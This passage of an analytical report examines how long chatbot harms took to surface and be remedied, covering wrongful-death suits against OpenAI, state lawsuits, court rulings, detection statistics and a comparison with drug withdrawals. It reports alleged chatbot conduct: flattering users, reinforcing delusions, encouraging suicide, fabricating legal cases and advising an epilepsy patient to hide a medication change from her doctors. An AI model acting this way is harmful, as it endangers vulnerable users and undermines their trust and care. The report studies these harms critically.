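| Habib | 22 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 175 days |

### What a filing date measures

A filing date shows only that a family had linked a death to a chatbot by then. They may have made the link within a week, but they still had to find a lawyer, who had to read the conversations, choose a legal theory and write the complaint. The time from death to lawsuit therefore includes both recognising the harm and preparing the case, and court records rarely separate the two.

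Lacey and Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman from Alabama, both died in June 2025, and both families blame ChatGPT. The Lacey family sued after five months and the Madison family after a year. Nothing about the chatbot explains the difference. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism that Al.com, a local news outlet, first wrote about the Madison suit in July 2026, a month after the filing.

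The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, shows how a case can stay hidden. She had epilepsy and used GPT-4o. Her parents allege that in January 2026 it first recommended medical supervision but then drew up a schedule, which no doctor had approved, for coming off her medicine. International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* reported that, by the family's account, it also advised her to conceal the change before a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test. If so, the chatbot discouraged her from involving her doctors, who were best placed to notice the danger.

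The medical examiner estimated that Wan died on 12 February. A family friend found her two days later, while her parents watched from China by video call. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that their complaint accused the company of in effect practising medicine without a licence.

California and Colorado generally allow two years to sue over a death. Most of these families sued well before the deadline, so it did not determine when they filed. Peralta's parents filed with about two months left. A family whose relative died in the summer of 2025 can still sue in California until the summer of 2027, so the list of deaths from that summer may be incomplete.

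Publicity probably matters more. Before the Raines sued in August 2025, few grieving parents would have thought to read a teenager's conversations with a homework aid, but many would have known to look afterwards. The seven November suits came 72 days after the Raines' suit. A rise in filings after a famous case may therefore mean that more families have recognised older harms, rather than that more people are being hurt.

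Lawyers also file suits in groups, so the filing dates cluster. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by late July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told a judge the number could soon reach 50 or more. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 complaints on 2 September. With the seven filed in April, that makes 37 complaints from one attack. Soelberg's estate sued about three weeks after his mother's, so two deaths in one house also produced two suits with different dates. Counting complaints as harms would therefore show a surge in the autumn of 2026 that mostly reflects how lawyers organised their work.

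James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, so his suit may still succeed, but the filing alone does not establish that the chatbot harmed him.

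### Nine states

An attorney general, the chief lawyer of a US state, can sue on behalf of the public without waiting for a bereaved family to do so. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes the state's claims as product liability, an allegation that the product was defective, and failure to warn. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

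According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the central charge is that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its product was safe when it was not. The states rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive buyers. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also ask the courts to stop OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure their safety, though this demand is only distantly related to the deaths.

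These suits mark recognition by public officials, though they are not findings. By that measure, the lag is long. The eight states sued 46 months after ChatGPT's launch, 29 months after GPT-4o's and nearly 14 months after the Raines did. Florida had sued about four months earlier than the eight.

The eight states shared lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the filings are not independent judgements. Events outside AI also affected the timing. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims brought by nearly every state about children's safety on its social networks. Several of the new claims resemble those against Meta, including the charge that the company designed its product to create dependence. A settlement of that size showed the states that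 such suits could succeed, and they sued OpenAI two months later.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It argued that, if the death could be attributed to any cause, the cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards.

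"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list. OpenAI's pre-launch checks already included questions about suicide, so the company plainly expected such conversations. Its stronger argument is that a user who deliberately evades a safeguard bears some responsibility for what follows. The Raines can answer that their son was a 16-year-old in distress, and that a safeguard which fails in long conversations fails the people who most need it. The figure of 100 can support either side, as evidence that the safeguard worked many times and that the conversation returned to suicide many times without anyone at OpenAI stepping in.

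In the coordinated California cases, OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The distinction matters because under American product liability law, plaintiffs may win by proving that a product's design was defective, without proving that the company was careless. If a court accepts OpenAI's description, the families lose some of their strongest claims, though not necessarily those based on negligence.

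Chatbot makers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. The plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by attacking the product's design, such as its memory and flattering manner, instead of particular sentences. That approach has worked against social networks. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict because there was evidence that design features had caused the harm regardless of content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

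OpenAI replied to the states that it had built protections for teenagers and would keep improving them. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. The suits are about the few who spend hours a day talking about their despair, and an average gives little information about them.

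OpenAI responded to the Wan family that she had used an older version. Its spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models were better at recognising when a situation needed urgent attention (Black Enterprise, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026). OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's withdrawal on 29 January and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the estimated date of her death.

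Tests by Nicholls and colleagues support this reply, since GPT-5.2 handled a deluded user far better than GPT-4o did. But OpenAI could make the same point in almost any case. It replaces or updates its models every few months, and families usually take several months to sue, so the version at issue will nearly always be an old one by the time the company has to answer. The reply is relevant to the danger today's users face, but not to whether OpenAI should have released the older model or kept it available for so long.

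The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, is harder to attribute to an old version of ChatGPT. He had used it occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, cameras and hiking routes, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. His parents allege that over three months it led him towards nihilism and the idea that death was a release, although it knew his age. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. He died on 22 April.

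That was 68 days after OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, so a newer model almost certainly answered him in his last weeks. The families' allegations therefore now reach beyond GPT-4o. One disputed case cannot show that the newer models are as dangerous as the old one, and even a safer model with hundreds of millions of users may be involved in some deaths. His parents also report that the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. This account of the police findings comes from the family, not a court.

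### Alleged warnings and documented ones

Several plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had warnings before the harm. According to Fortune (2025), the Raines claim that its systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement first. They add that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Tumbler Ridge families allege OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities. The states point to whistleblowers who say the company knew of dangers and did too little about them.

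If the Tumbler Ridge claim is true, the reporting delay in that case is negative, because OpenAI had a warning before anybody was hurt. But when an automated system marks a conversation as risky, the company has information that no person has recognised until an employee reads it. Gupta's forum complaint about Microsoft's Sydney was in much the same position. Only internal records can show whether and when the Tumbler Ridge flags reached somebody with the power to act.

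Plaintiffs seldom have such records when they sue. They have the conversations, which they can usually recover from the user's phone or account, and whatever the company has published. They get its internal messages later, in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A complaint's quotations from the chat are therefore better supported than its claims about decisions inside OpenAI, though lawyers choose which messages to quote. In the Wan case, The New York Times reviewed chat records itself. They reportedly included an assurance that she had "absolutely no need to worry", and her neurologist told the newspaper that taking her off the medicine would have been inappropriate.

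The Wan family also cites OpenAI's public Model Spec. It makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives lower authority to the guidance against giving regulated medical advice, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her parents argue that the company knew how to build the protection she needed. The Model Spec shows that OpenAI could set a hard limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. It does not show that anyone there foresaw a case like hers, and a complete ban on medical advice would also have withheld useful answers from many other people.

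The medical findings also do not settle what caused her death. The examiner recorded it as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and tests found little of the medicine in her blood. Both findings fit her parents' account, but they do not establish that she would have kept taking the medicine if the chatbot had answered differently.

Outside the courts, the best evidence of internal warnings is that OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the flattering update of April 2025. OpenAI released it nearly two weeks after Raine died, so their doubts cannot have been about the version he used. The episode shows how the company weighed its testers' doubts that spring, but not what it knew about him.

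### Rulings so far

In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Lawyers have read the ruling differently. National Law Review reported that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* said the question remained open. Much of the difference comes from the stage of the case, at which the judge had to decide whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and had no evidence to weigh. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech.

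Character.AI and Google then settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before any court reached the merits. For dating recognition, the settlement marks the end of a dispute rather than a finding of harm. The parties did not publish the terms, and the documents that a trial might have made public have mostly stayed private.

On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco ordered that the California suits against OpenAI be handled together, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy counted 12. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. Coordination spares the parties from repeating the same discovery in every case, but it means the Raines, who sued first, must move at the pace of a large group.

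On 13 April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, which OpenAI had asked him to throw out because of the Adams estate's parallel suit in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quoted his reason, that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. The ruling was procedural, but at trial a court may have to decide the cause of each death separately, even though one set of conversations led up to both.

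Some harms may also never reach a verdict because they involve no physical injury. A federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims in an online gambling case, holding that the state's law requires a physical injury in a product liability suit. Where that rule applies, a person who lost a job, a marriage or months of their life to a delusion may have no such claim, while the family of someone who died does. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in California in October 2026 over what their lawyers call psychosis induced by ChatGPT. Both are now recovering, according to Tech Justice Law.

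KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that at the start of December 2026 it was still unsettled whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for any of the deaths. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. If a jury decided the Raine case in the summer of 2027, its verdict would come more than two years after Raine's death and about three years after the release of GPT-4o, which by then would have been gone from ChatGPT for well over a year.

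## Why some harms surface in days and others in years

Microsoft took Tay offline within a day of its launch, but Character.AI had been open to the public for 25 months before a family sued over a death. Every lag in the table runs from the start event in the second column.

| Case | Start event | First report | Acknowledgement | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, racist posts | Launch, 23 March 2016 | Hours | 1 day | Less than a day |
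| Grok, antisemitic posts | Code change, 7 July 2025 | Next morning | 19 hours | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, flattery | Update, 24 April 2025 | 1 to 2 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| Bing Chat, hostility | Public preview, 7 February 2023 | 6 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| Sydney test in India, hostility | Forum complaint, 23 November 2022 | 0 days | 84 days | 86 days |
| ChatGPT, reinforced delusions | GPT-4o launch, 13 May 2024 | 10 months | 13 months | 15 months |
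| ChatGPT, death of Adam Raine | GPT-4o launch, 13 May 2024 | 15 months | 15 months | 16 to 17 months |
| Character.AI, death of Sewell Setzer | Public launch, September 2022 | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| Replika, unwanted sexual messages | Public launch, November 2017 | 62 months | None dated | 63 months |

The six-day figure for Bing Chat is based on a user's Twitter post of 13 February 2023, reproduced in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. The Sydney interval starts at the complaint because outsiders don't know when that version went into service. For Replika, the first report is the Vice article, although users had already been complaining in app store reviews. In the Raine and Setzer cases, the companies promised better safeguards but did not accept that a chatbot had contributed to either death.

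The time to the first report ranges from hours to more than five years. In every case, the first remedy came within about five months of the first report. Most of the variation therefore arises before anyone reports the problem, or at least before anyone reports it where people are paying attention. Nine cases are too few to rank the possible reasons precisely, partly because the reasons overlap, as the faults that were easy to see were mostly also public and unpopular.

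### Faults that one conversation reveals

Anyone who read Grok's praise of Hitler or ChatGPT's enthusiasm for selling excrement on a stick could tell that something was wrong. A chatbot's agreement that reality might be a simulation is harder to judge, because the user may be writing a story or discussing philosophy. The harm to people such as Eugene Torres happened over weeks, mostly outside the chat.

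Bing Chat's hostility tended to appear in long sessions, but a stranger could still read Roose's whole conversation in one sitting and see where it went wrong, without knowing anything about him. These sessions were long only by the standards of a web search. Microsoft said that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Replika fits this explanation badly. A sexual message sent after the user has asked the chatbot to stop is plainly a fault, and a single screen shows it, yet the press report came more than five years after the launch. The death of Bowen Wan does not fit either. If GPT-4o drew up a schedule for coming off her epilepsy medicine, as her parents allege, a neurologist could have recognised the danger from that reply alone. As far as anyone knows, no neurologist saw it while she was alive, and even an obvious fault goes unrecognised until someone competent sees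 it.

### Public posts and private logs

Tay and Grok replied to people on a public social network, so thousands of strangers could read what the bots wrote. These two cases have the shortest lags in the table. Setzer and Raine talked to chatbots in private accounts, and Raine's parents found his conversations only after he died.

Conversations with Bing Chat and GPT-4o were also private, but users chose to publish some of them. People readily post replies that amuse or annoy them. A teenager who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is much less likely to post the conversation, and a man who believes he has uncovered a secret may think it dangerous to share.

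However, public evidence does not help if nobody with influence reads it. Gupta's complaint about Sydney was on Microsoft's forum for 84 days before the company acknowledged such behaviour. In February 2023, an acknowledgement came two days after a public post. The company was the same and the chatbot's replies were very similar, so the two episodes are close to a controlled comparison, although the model may have changed in between.

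The problem surfaced in February rather than November because the audience had changed. In November a customer service representative read the complaint and did not understand it. In February the preview was available in more than 169 countries, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*, and The New York Times put Roose's conversation on its front page. Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft as saying it had already updated the service several times in response to feedback. By then, engineers were looking for complaints and journalists were competing to find them.

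Replika's reviews had the same problem as Gupta's post. Anyone could read them, but the Italian authority cited such comments only after the press had reported the story.

### Replies that users enjoy

Unlike insults, praise gives users no reason to complain. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which people preferred and trusted flattering replies. The flattery also made them more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel. Flattered users may therefore drift away from the friends who could have noticed a problem. This would explain why delusions took much longer to surface than hostility.

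Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update began within two days, even though its training had rewarded users' approval and users in OpenAI's A/B test liked it, which should have kept the problem hidden for months. An average preference can hide a large minority who feel the opposite, and in a service with about 500 million weekly users, even a small minority can fill social media with screenshots. The update also praised absurd ideas, which made the flattery funny. The model OpenAI restored afterwards had a subtler version of the same fault and caused no comparable outcry.

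Tay's harm was recognised quickly, even though the users who coaxed it into racist remarks were enjoying themselves, because other people could see the remarks. A user's enjoyment delays recognition mainly when that user is the only witness.

A company may not act on complaints about its chatbot's replies. Many Replika users complained about the chatbot's sexual messages, but others were paying Replika's maker, Luka, for a romantic companion.

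### Harms that also happen without a chatbot

A harm is quicker to recognise when its background rate, meaning how often it occurs without the chatbot, is low. When Bing's chatbot declared its love for a journalist, nobody needed statistics to blame it, because no search engine had done so before and the background rate was practically zero. Suicide and psychosis have always occurred, and a person who dies by suicide after using ChatGPT might have died without it.

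The age-adjusted suicide rate in the United States was 14.1 per 100,000 people in 2023 (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*). If, as a purely hypothetical example, using a chatbot caused one additional suicide a year for every 100,000 users, a short calculation would give the number of users needed to detect the increase.

Let *b* be the background rate, *e* the excess rate and *N* the number of user-years, where one person using the chatbot for one year counts as one user-year. Without any effect, the expected number of deaths among users is *bN*. Counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count, √(*bN*). The chatbot adds *eN* deaths. These reach *z* standard deviations when

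*eN* = *z*√(*bN*)

and therefore when

*N* = *z*²*b* / *e*²

Suppose the background rate *b* is 14 deaths per 100,000 user-years, the chatbot adds an excess *e* of 1 per 100,000, and the detection threshold *z* is two standard deviations. Then *N* is 4 × 0.00014 / 0.00001², or 5.6 million user-years. Over that many user-years, the background rate would produce 784 deaths, with a standard deviation of 28, and the chatbot would add 56. A chatbot with 100 million users reaches 5.6 million user-years in about three weeks.

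Because the excess is squared in the formula, halving it multiplies the necessary user-years by four:

| Excess deaths per 100,000 users a year | User-years needed | Time with 100 million users | Time with 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 million | 20 days | 2 days |
| 0.5 | 22.4 million | 82 days | 7 days |
| 0.1 | 560 million | 5.6 years | 170 days |

Two standard deviations is a modest threshold. Chance alone would produce a count that high about 2 per cent of the time, and a real excess of this size would fall below the threshold about half the time. Doubling the user-years, to roughly six weeks of use by 100 million people, would raise the chance of detecting the excess to about 80 per cent.

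ChatGPT had at least 100 million weekly users throughout the ten months between GPT-4o's launch and the emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025. That is more than 80 million user-years, about 15 times the number in the example. If an effect this large existed, there were more than enough users to detect it, but nobody had a way to link deaths to use.

### Linking deaths to conversations

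Death certificates do not normally record which apps a person used. OpenAI has the conversations but is not told when a user dies, so it sees only that the account has become inactive. To apply the formula, somebody would have to compare a list of users with a register of deaths and count the matches.

National statistics cannot replace this match. If 100 million of the users were American, one extra suicide per 100,000 users a year would mean 1,000 more deaths, about 2 per cent of the 49,316 suicides recorded in 2023. The national total fell by more than 1,500 between 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A rise of 1,000 could not be distinguished from changes of that size, so a steady national rate does not show that chatbots are harmless.

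The calculation also assumes that the background rate is known and that users are comparable to the general population. Both assumptions are doubtful, and having more users would not fix either. The American suicide rate was 13.5 in 2020, 14.2 in 2022 and, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, 13.7 in 2024. These changes are nearly as large as the excess in the example.

Suicide rates differ widely between groups of people. In 2023 the US rate per 100,000 was 22.7 for men and 5.9 for women, and state rates ran from 7.2 in New Jersey to 28.2 in Alaska. A chatbot whose users were half men would have a background rate of about 14.3, and one whose users were 56 per cent men would have a rate of about 15.3. If researchers didn't notice that difference in the share of men, they could mistake its effect for a chatbot causing one death per 100,000 users each year. Lonely or depressed people may also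 use chatbots more than others do, which would raise the rate among users even if the chatbot had no effect.

A careful study would compare users with non-users of the same age, sex, place and medical history, or heavy users with light ones. Differences in loneliness would still be a problem, because medical files rarely record loneliness.

The background suicide rate is much lower for the youngest users. Among Americans aged 10 to 14, it was 2.1 per 100,000 for girls and 2.5 for boys in 2023, and 481 children of that age died by suicide. With *b* at 2.3, detecting the same excess of 1 per 100,000 takes only about 920,000 user-years. By this formula, the harm should be easier to detect early in Setzer and Peralta's age group, but both deaths came to public attention through lawsuits.

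Researchers and families have so far relied on a second method, reading what the chatbot wrote to one person. It needs no background rate, but it depends on judgement. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. It warned that the press accounts were based on what families and journalists inferred, not on measurements of dependency.

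Doctors can recognise harms better when they treat the patient. Schechner and Jargon (2025), in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, reported that leading psychiatrists had seen patients or reviewed files in dozens of cases over nine months. Keith Sakata, of the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 12 patients in hospital and three in an outpatient clinic. He thought the chatbot might not introduce a delusion but was "complicit" in cycling it back to the patient. The article appeared on 28 December 2025, more than 19 months after GPT-4o's launch and six months after The New York Times investigation. Doctors who had read the news knew what to ask about, so these cases are not independent of the publicity.

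Altman has also said on X that serious problems can occur for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states, according to Information for Practice's *'ChatGPT Psychosis'* (2025). This may well be true, but like OpenAI's October estimates, it doesn't establish how many of those users ChatGPT made worse.

Matching accounts to deaths would intrude on people's privacy, because the most relevant accounts hold their most intimate conversations. *An Echo Chamber of One* acknowledges a trade-off between safety, usefulness and privacy, and suggests secure logs that investigators could consult after a serious event, much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder. Such logs would help investigators establish what happened in a single case, but not calculate a rate, since they would open the logs only after something had gone wrong.

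### Who has a duty to report

In Britain, people can report suspected harm from a medicine to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adapting the scheme to mental health harms from AI. Developers would give users and families an easy way to report, and regulators would be responsible for making the voluntary system compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that reports from developers and users would reduce companies' advantage over governments in knowing what goes wrong.

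The nearest substitutes are public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Its entries can appear days or months after the events. The paper describes a trial model that estimates this delay, divides the number of incidents by a measure of how many people use the systems, and uses Google search data to separate a rise in harm from a rise in attention. The model would help with the background-rate problem only if the measure of use were good.

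Incident databases draw heavily on the news, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out, so they are more likely to include incidents that are new, emotive or fatal. They can shorten the time between one newspaper story and a wider search for similar cases, but they do little to reveal a harm before a journalist hears of it.

In these cases, a duty to report only partly explains how quickly harms surfaced. Users complained about Tay, Bing Chat and GPT-4o within hours or days, though no law required them to. Officials with the power to act also need to know there is a problem. Italy's data protection authority had the power to stop Replika and used it within three weeks of the Vice report, but that report came 62 months after launch.

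A duty to report is most useful where the user will not or cannot complain. The Danish psychiatric records, for example, would probably hold more cases if doctors had to ask about chatbots. A legal deadline alone shortens only the time between connecting a harm to a chatbot and reporting it. *Scheming in the wild* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. A company cannot meet that deadline for an incident it has not connected to its product.

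### Invented court cases

Invented legal citations, a harm outside mental health, met nearly all the conditions for quick recognition. The fault was visible in one reply, court filings were on the public record, and opposing lawyers had a strong reason to check them. A chatbot produces text that resembles the text it learned from, so when a lawyer asks for precedents, it can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a judgment that no court gave.

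Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without looking up any cases. The judge described what followed in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

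| Date (2023) | Event | Days after ChatGPT's launch | Days after the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The lawyers file the invented cases | 91 | 0 |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers write that they cannot find most of them | 105 | 14 |
| 11 April | The judge orders the lawyers to produce copies | 132 | 41 |
| 25 May | The lawyers begin to admit what happened | 176 | 85 |
| 22 June | The judge imposes sanctions | 204 | 113 |

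The reporting delay was 14 days, and the report came in a court document from someone with a professional reason to check. Anyone can look up a citation in a legal database in minutes. The volume and page given for one of the cases, *Varghese*, belonged to a different judgment, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it did not exist.

The lawyers then took 71 days to begin admitting the truth. Schwartz had been unable to find the full text of *Varghese*. He testified that he thought the judgment might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he never imagined ChatGPT could have made it up. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers submitted excerpts of the invented cases, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. The reported decision, *Mata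 v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), imposed a $5,000 sanction.

In this case the chatbot's users were slow to accept the harm, whereas in the others the developer was. The users liked ChatGPT's answer and had a professional reason to defend it. The harm fell on the opposing lawyers and the court, who spent time and money exposing what ChatGPT had invented. Someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot may report it sooner than the user would.

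A judge sanctioned the lawyers 204 days after ChatGPT's launch. Three times as long after GPT-4o's launch, no court had made any finding in the Raine case. The two periods are not quite comparable, because the judge ruled on the lawyers' conduct, not on OpenAI's, and did not have to decide whether the chatbot had caused an illness or a death. The sanctions did not change ChatGPT, so the lawyers' case has no remedy delay to compare with the others.

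The 91 days before the filing may also overstate how long this harm took to appear, because other lawyers could have submitted invented cases earlier without being caught. The same problem affects every lag in the table.

### How medicines compare

Recognising the harms of medicines takes years, even though medicines have checks that chatbots lack: companies test them in controlled trials before sale, doctors record who takes them, and regulators collect reports of suspected harm.

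A 2017 study in JAMA by Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of them, about a third, later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the strongest warning on an American drug label) or an FDA safety announcement. For half of those 71, the first event came within 4.2 years of approval.

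Other studies give different figures because they looked at other medicines or events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found a median of 2.2 years to the first safety action for 52 cancer medicines that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence. An older JAMA study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a medicine's introduction.

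*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured the intervals most like those used for chatbots. The study identified medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and searched the literature for the first report of the reaction responsible. The last column below gives the lags for delusions in ChatGPT users, from GPT-4o's launch to its removal, the closest equivalent to a withdrawal.

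| Interval | All 462 medicines (median) | Launched after 1960 (median) | ChatGPT, delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years | 10 months |
| First report to withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years | 11 months |
| Launch to withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years | 21 months |

The first two intervals add up to the third in a single case, but medians do not add this way, which is why the first two medians, 4 and 3 years, do not sum to the third, 10 years.

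Reports of harm from newer medicines came sooner after launch, and Onakpoya and colleagues credit better monitoring for much of this. But companies and regulators did not act any faster, and they can still take years to respond to a first report. Doctors also still under-report harms, because they may not know how to use the reporting system, may forget or may have conflicts of interest.

The evidence for withdrawal was usually weak. Reports of individual patients were the best evidence for 71 per cent of the withdrawn medicines. Regulators have therefore often acted on the kind of evidence that now exists about chatbots, without waiting for a trial or an estimate of how often the harm occurred. They may have withdrawn some useful medicines by mistake, and the paper warns that withdrawals without firm evidence can be contentious.

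Comparing these figures with the faster recognition of ChatGPT's harms is unfair to medicines in several ways. Trials remove many common harms before a medicine reaches the market, and the ones that remain are rare or slow to develop. Chatbots are released without such trials, so some of their harms are easily detected ones that a trial would have caught. Onakpoya and colleagues also counted only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, whereas the chatbot cases are those that reached the press or the courts within a few years. A pill keeps the same composition for decades, while a developer may replace a chatbot's model before anyone has finished studying it.

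Medicines and chatbots differ even more in their number of users. A medicine taken by 100,000 people would need 56 years to accumulate the 5.6 million user-years in the suicide example, while ChatGPT accumulates them in days. The developer of a chatbot with a billion users therefore can't attribute slow detection of a rare harm to a shortage of users, as drug regulators often can with patients.

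## How the record distorts the lags

ChatGPT is about four years old, so any of its harms that take five years to recognise are not yet in the record. Their absence makes the recorded lags too short on average, a bias statisticians call right truncation. Newspapers and databases also cover some kinds of harm and miss others, and some of the harms they report may be unrelated to chatbots.

### Harms too slow to appear yet

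Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot causes ten kinds of harm, which observers recognise 1 week, 1 month, 3 months, 6 months, and 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 years after its launch. Four years after launch, observers have recognised seven of them, with a median lag of 6 months and a mean of about 1 year. For all ten, the median is 18 months and the mean is almost 3 years.

| Age of the chatbot | Harms recognised so far | Median lag of those harms |
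|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 3 months |
| 2 years | 6 | 4.5 months |
| 4 years | 7 | 6 months |
| 5 years | 8 | 9 months |
| 7 years | 9 | 12 months |
| 10 years | 10 | 18 months |

The median lag rises sixfold as the chatbot ages, even though the chatbot and its observers stay the same. For the same reason, a new product tends to look more closely monitored than an old one. Italy issued its order against Replika 63 months after the chatbot launched. A harm that took as long to surface in ChatGPT would not appear until February 2028.

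The comparison with medicines has the same weakness. Onakpoya and colleagues' list of withdrawals ended in 2013, so a medicine launched in 2005 could appear on it only if it was withdrawn within about eight years. This cutoff probably partly explains the shorter times to withdrawal they found for newer medicines.

### How epidemiologists correct for it

Epidemiologists face this problem at the start of an outbreak. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, gave the example of people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 20 March could be in that group only if they died within about 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about 5, so the group's average time to death is too short. The bias is worst while an epidemic is growing, according to *Best practices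 for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, because many of the cases are recent. Many chatbot versions are recent too, because developers are releasing new ones quickly.

The correction takes account of how long each case could have taken and still be in the sample. Let *t* be the lag of a recognised harm and *c* the time from the release to the date of the analysis. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability of a lag of length *t*, and *F*(*c*) the probability of a lag no longer than *c*. A naive analysis gives the case a probability of *f*(*t*). The corrected analysis uses

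*f*(*t*) / *F*(*c*)

because the harm could enter the sample only if its lag was no longer than *c*. The analyst then looks for the distribution of lags that makes the whole set of cases most probable. A three-month lag in a chatbot released four months ago is weak evidence that lags are short, since a longer one could not have appeared.

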